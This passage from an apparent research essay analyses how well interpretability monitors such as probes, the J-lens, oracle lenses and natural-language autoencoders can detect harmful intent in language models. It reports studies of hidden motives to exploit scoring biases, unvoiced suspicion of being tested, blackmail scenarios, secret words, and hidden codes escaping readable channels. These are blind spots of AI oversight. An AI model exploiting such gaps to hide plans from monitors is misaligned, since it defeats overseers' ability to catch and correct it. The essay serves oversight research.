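With L = 0.3 and D = 4, the harm can vary by 1.2 and the error is at most 0.6. If the limit on acceptable harm is 1.0, a developer can clear a run with an estimate up to 0.4, because the true harm is then at most 1.0. An estimate above 1.6 means that the true harm exceeds the limit, and estimates in between leave the question undecided. A monitor that read more of the activation and so cut D to 2 would halve the error, and the developer could then clear estimates up to 0.7.

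The factor of one half depends on knowing the middle of the range. A developer who has measured the harm in only one state with a given reading doesn't know whether that state's harm is in the middle of the range or at the bottom. If the measured harm was 0.3, the harm in another state with the same reading could be as high as 1.5.

For real language models, nobody knows L or D. Comparing pairs of runs gives only a lower bound on L, because an untested pair could always show a larger value. The layer-by-layer bounds from the last section give upper limits, but these are far too loose to be useful. L is probably not zero for the J-lens, because swapping the remainder still changed 6% of the answers when the relevant J-space coordinates were clamped, though perhaps no input produces those states. D may well be large, since most of the variance lies outside the J-space. So the bound can't yet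 certify anything about a model like Claude. Certifying a model with this bound would require showing either that its behaviour depends little on the unread part, or that the unread part can't vary much once the reading is known.

### What readings at several layers can recover

A monitor can read the same direction at many layers, and a component that is invisible at one layer may affect the reading at the next. Control engineers face a similar problem when they work out the state of a machine from a few sensors. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman worked out when this is possible for linear systems, and called the property observability.

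In a linear system, the state x changes at each step by multiplication with a matrix A, and the sensors report y, which is the state multiplied by a matrix C:

x_next = A x and y = C x

The first reading is then C x₀, the second is C A x₀ and the third is C A² x₀, where x₀ is the starting state. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on gives the observability matrix. If the state has n coordinates, the readings determine x₀ if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning n linearly independent rows. For a single sensor, readings after the nth never raise the rank, because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹.

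In the earlier example, each layer added 0.5u − 0.5v to the monitored coordinate m and left u and v unchanged. If v is absent, the state is just (m, u), and two readings give the rows

(1, 0) and (1, 0.5)

These are independent, so the rank is 2 out of 2, and u equals twice the difference between the readings. For example, readings of 0 and 1 give u = 2. Two layers are therefore enough to recover u, even though the monitor never reads it directly.

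With v present, three readings give the rows

(1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, −0.5) and (1, 1, −1)

The third row is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is only 2 out of 3. The readings determine m and the difference u − v, but not u itself. The states (0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) both give a reading of 0 at every layer, although the behaviour, which equals u, is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Adding a second sensor that reads v would help because it raises the rank to 3, but a deeper network wouldn't.

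A safety monitor doesn't need full rank, because it only has to recover the harm. If the harm were u − v instead of u, the rank-2 readings would be enough. They would also be enough if v were half of u in every reachable state, even if not in other states, because u would then be twice the difference.

Passing the rank test can still leave a monitor useless in practice. Suppose u shrinks by 10% at each layer while v stays constant. The rank is now 3, and the monitor can recover u from three readings y₀, y₁ and y₂:

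u = 20 (2y₁ − y₀ − y₂)

Starting from (0, 2, 2), the readings are 0, 0 and −0.1, which correctly give 2. But an error of 0.01 in the middle reading shifts the answer by 0.4. The cancellation is no longer perfect, so the answer can be recovered from exact readings, but it is close enough to perfect that a little noise can hide the answer.

The test applies only loosely to language models because their layers are nonlinear, so the matrix A depends on the activation. Different weights at each layer aren't a serious obstacle, since one can multiply the matrices in order. A rank computed at one activation shows whether the readings can distinguish it from nearby activations, but a distant activation could still give the same readings and lead to different behaviour. The test can also miss information that the readings contain. If a layer adds u² to the reading, the slope at u = 0 is zero and the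 test doesn't detect u, even though the reading reveals its size but not its sign.

One probe read at 60 layers gives at most 60 rows, while the residual stream may have 4,096 dimensions. In a linear approximation, the probe therefore recovers only a small part of the activation, and it can detect the harm only if the harm depends on the few combinations of dimensions it does recover.

The J-lens has the opposite problem. A complete list of its scores at one layer would usually determine nearly everything about the activation's direction, but a person who reads only the top of the list misses most of that information. In the early layers, even the complete list leaves some directions unread, because the J-lens vectors there occupy a low-rank subspace, as Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

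### What a test set can guarantee

Statistical guarantees avoid the need to know L, D or A. A developer collects cases of harmful behaviour, runs the monitor on them and counts the misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 300 gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

With no misses in 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

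All of these have to be harmful cases, because the absence of an alarm on a harmless run is no evidence about misses. They also have to be independent, because three hundred rewordings of the same scenario may provide little more evidence than one.

The main limitation is that the bound covers only cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose a tenth of the harmful cases in actual use are of a kind missing from the test set, and the monitor misses all of them. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, even though the test was done correctly. This is a realistic worry because developers seldom have hundreds of natural examples of serious misbehaviour. They usually have to instruct a model to lie or train one to misbehave, and nobody knows how well such examples represent a model that comes to deceive in some other way.

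The LD/2 bound would cover every reachable state, including those an optimiser finds, but nobody can compute it. Anyone with labelled cases can compute a test bound, but it stops applying when the cases change. A certified radius doesn't replace either bound, because it limits changes in the reading, not the harm possible at a given reading.

### What the J-lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens could be very useful for monitoring. It takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it on many transcripts and review the suspicious ones. But they decline to say that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that any sophisticated plan must appear there, because, as described earlier, habitual behaviour can bypass the J-space and a plan's key concept may have no single-token name.

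Some of the limitations they list elsewhere weaken the case further. At some positions, they couldn't make sense of the top words, and they don't know whether these are noise or real content they failed to recognise. Nobody can predict which tasks will use the J-space, so a developer who sees nothing alarming in the J-lens often can't tell whether the relevant reasoning should have appeared there.

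The J-lens also lists concepts without showing how they are related. A reading with "user", "lied" and "assistant" near the top could come from a user who lied to the assistant or from an assistant that lied to the user. If both cases produce the same list, the central condition fails, even though the lens has shown every concept involved.

The J-lens also can't show content that isn't currently affecting the output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* points out that the lens is built entirely from effects on the output, so such content comes out near zero. An empty reading may therefore mean that the model can't do the task, that the lens can't decode content that is present, or that the content is currently having no effect. The last possibility matters if the model stores something and acts on it many tokens later, although the lens may detect the content once the model uses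 it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions that deal with the vocabulary problem. The first is the template lens, which they used for the "Tchaikovsky" swap described earlier. They took about 12,700 common words, had Claude write short passages that each lead up to one of them, and averaged the model's activations just before the word. The vector for a word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

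where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. By the identity for Gaussian activations that Yan and colleagues used to analyse the J-lens, this vector should point roughly where a J-lens vector for the whole word would.

On 126 two-hop prompts, the J-lens found one-token intermediate concepts well but did much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer. In the final layer, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. A few words also came up in many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, and the researchers filtered them out. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary beforehand, which is a drawback for a monitor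 meant to catch plans nobody anticipated.

The oracle lens removes this restriction. The researchers trained one model to turn any phrase into a template-like vector and then froze it. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation as closely as possible. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the whitened variance on average. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail test, the J-lens showed only "black", while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing", a phrase that also shows who is doing what to whom.

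The 31% can't be compared directly with the J-space's share of the variance, which is below 10%, because whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. More than two-thirds of the whitened variance remains unexplained, and the 31% figure doesn't indicate whether that part affects behaviour.

### Translating whole activations into text

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, attempts to put the entire activation into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the monitored model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few hundred words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the squared error

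||h − AR(z)||²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable. To start with readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written, and a KL penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far.

The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance, far more than the J-space component does. The unexplained 20–40% could still matter a great deal, since the much smaller J-space component is enough to control most two-hop answers.

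NLAs find things that models don't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to read 50 random tokens from each of a set of Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts, and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. The NLA also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. But on one test, where the model could resort to blackmail, the model voiced the suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, because the suspicion occupied a small part of a long response and most of the random tokens fell elsewhere.

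An NLA can also read content outside the J-space, at least when an experimenter injects it. An independent experimenter took concept vectors for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as "elephants" and "loneliness", and split each into a part inside and a part outside the main directions of a J-lens. The experimenter injected each part at equal strength and asked the model whether it noticed a thought. The model named the concept 80% of the time for inside parts and never for outside parts. The NLA that Anthropic had released for this model named the concept every time, whichever part was injected. When the experimenter combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another, the model named the inside concept in three of twelve trials and never named the outside one, while the NLA named both concepts in all twelve.

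This is encouraging for anyone who wants wider coverage, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The experimenter tried several boundaries between "inside" and "outside", and the clean result appeared with 2,000 directions. With 200 directions and 16 concepts, the model named the outside part about half the time and never named the inside part. The split also used a fixed set of directions, so the outside part isn't the same as the remainder in the Claude experiments. The injections were also strong. In a separate check where the concept was a minor part of the activation, the NLA named it 46% of the time, and never named it when there was no injection. A concept that arises naturally may be harder to read than any of these injected ones.

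What an NLA reveals also depends on the depth at which it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive was to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers during training. The output of an NLA reading just before the middle of the model mentioned this motive. The output of NLAs reading two-thirds of the way through didn't, although it often mentioned the particular biases.

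Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B. They used versions of the model that keep a secret word. On six of these, an NLA trained at layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when they fed it an activation from an earlier layer. An NLA they then trained on 28 layers at once recovered more of the secret words. It also detected more concepts injected at layer 12, as expected, since it could read that layer directly.

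More training doesn't reliably close such gaps. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their scores improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA became worse at naming the historical period of a text and the methods behind the model's mental arithmetic, even though its reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that training may replace information an auditor wants with information that is better for reconstruction, such as quotations from the prompt. Other scores may have stopped improving because the activations don't contain more of the information.

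There is a mathematical reason why reconstruction can ignore an important difference. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, consider activations of length one and ask how small the squared error can be, given a description z. The answer is

2 − 2 ||μ(z)||

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, so the error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left still average to zero and the error is still 2. If the horizontal activations were harmful and the vertical ones harmless, training would give the verbaliser no reason to mention it. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, based on removing noise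 from activations, that does reward this kind of information.

### When the text is wrong

A monitor that produces sentences can also make things up. Lek and colleagues checked the claims in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, the text the model had been reading contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims (76.4% for the Llama NLA used in the injection test). The descriptions were still informative. A second model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

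The NLA's reward depends only on the reconstruction, so a misleading clue can earn as much reward as a true statement. This is how a description can be both useful and unreliable. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the text was about a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA produced several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Their spelling overlaps with the real name, which may help the reconstructor.

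A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the model, though. A model may privately suspect that it is being tested even if nothing in the text it is reading suggests a test. The 75% therefore measures how far the descriptions stray from the text. It doesn't directly measure how often they misdescribe what the model represents, and there is usually nothing to check that against.

The studies disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Better reconstruction didn't make the text more truthful in either study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur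 over several tokens, because both kinds of claim were more often true in the cases the researchers could check.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem is more fundamental than occasional errors. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a walk in Paris" whenever the model planned to falsify a report, and at no other time. The reconstructor could learn to reproduce the activation perfectly from that phrase, while a person reading it would see nothing wrong.

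Such an NLA would meet the central condition for a complete monitor, because harmful and harmless states would never share a reading, but the person would misinterpret those readings. Monitoring more layers, which is the remedy for missing coverage, wouldn't help with this. A developer with labelled examples could, however, learn that "a walk in Paris" means falsification.

### Two monitors instead of one

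If each monitor is unreliable, a developer might run several and investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, for two such monitors, the joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

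where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, which is much closer to the bad case than to the good one. The developer also has to accept more false alarms. Two monitors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can together raise false alarms on up to 2% of harmless cases.

Two monitors can also help by confirming each other's alarms. Neel Nanda, in his part of Dehaene and colleagues, argues that more techniques are valuable for this reason, even if they are unreliable. Suppose that 1% of runs are harmful, and that each monitor catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. After one alarm, the chance that the run is harmful is about 48%. After two independent alarms, it is about 99%. The absence of an alarm from both monitors is much less informative if they share a blind spot, because both can then miss the same harmful run.

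Probes, lenses and NLAs are likely to share blind spots. They usually read the same residual stream, often at similar depths, so they all miss information held elsewhere in the model. Any monitor built from J-lens readings also misses whatever the lens misses. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the monitored model, so it may have trouble describing anything that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model can't name.

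Bazzani and Mossing cite earlier work that gives a more direct sign of a shared limit. In that work, several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the plain transcript at predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Perhaps the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't provide that information.

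Monitors that work differently seem to miss different things. In the test of the model with a hidden motive, a method that breaks activations into a fixed set of learned features found individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system. The NLA did detect that idea. In a preliminary trial of the line-length task on Llama, the J-lens showed the character count, while the NLA gave only vague and partly invented descriptions. These two cases show that the misses don't always coincide, but not how strongly they are correlated. A developer can find that out by counting how often all the monitors miss the same harmful case. The bound for 300 trials also applies to this joint count, again only for cases drawn the same way.

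### Forcing the computation through readable concepts

So far, the model has been fixed and the monitor has had to read it as well as it can. The alternative is to build a model whose computation has to pass through something readable. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network converts the input into scores for named concepts, and the second part sees only those scores. An image classifier might have to decide whether a bird has a curved beak and a red crown before it can name the species. If c stands for the concept scores, the output is

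output = g(c)

Two states with the same c must then produce the same output, so the central condition holds by construction for anything that depends only on the output. D is zero because there is no unmonitored component after the bottleneck.

Gurnee and colleagues mention proposals to build something like this into a language model or a similar network, such as the "consciousness prior" and transformers with a shared workspace. Both add a narrow channel that information has to pass through. They contrast these with the J-space, which emerged in ordinary models without anyone imposing it. This difference matters for guarantees because nothing forces a model like Claude to send a computation through the J-space.

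It also matters which network contains the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a method that passes an activation through a small set of learned concepts before a second model answers questions about it. This limits what the second model can base its answers on, which should make them easier to check, but it doesn't restrict the monitored model's own computation.

Even a bottleneck in the right place can leak. Researchers found that concept scores in image classifiers often carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The scores are usually decimals, so a network can use the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 for "curved beak" to pass on something about the background. A person would read both scores as a curved beak, but the second part of the network may treat them differently. The guarantee still holds for the exact scores, but not for the concepts a person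 takes them to mean. Rounding each score to yes or no closes this channel but usually makes the classifier less accurate. Some designs recover the accuracy by adding an unlabelled channel beside the concepts, but this reintroduces an unmonitored component.

Text can leak hidden information in the same way. An NLA has a bottleneck made of words, because the reconstructor sees only the description. In early runs without training on summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The two copies had evidently developed a code that a reader couldn't understand. The researchers tested their final NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers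 still expect such a code to emerge eventually with enough further training.

The oracle lens has less room for one, because its reconstructor is frozen before the other model learns to propose phrases. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it fabricates less than an NLA for this reason, though it also reconstructs much less of the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead changes the monitored model so that its activations are easier to decode. It also judges faithfulness claim by claim, so that a good overall reconstruction can't hide a false statement.

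In a language model, a bottleneck would have to cover every route from the computation to the output. A bottleneck in the residual stream at a single layer wouldn't be enough, because attention in later layers can fetch information from earlier positions. That information would have to pass through the bottleneck too, and so would any other memory the model carries from token to token. The model would then have to copy names, count characters and track grammar through the same readable channel, and most of that activity currently happens outside the J-space.
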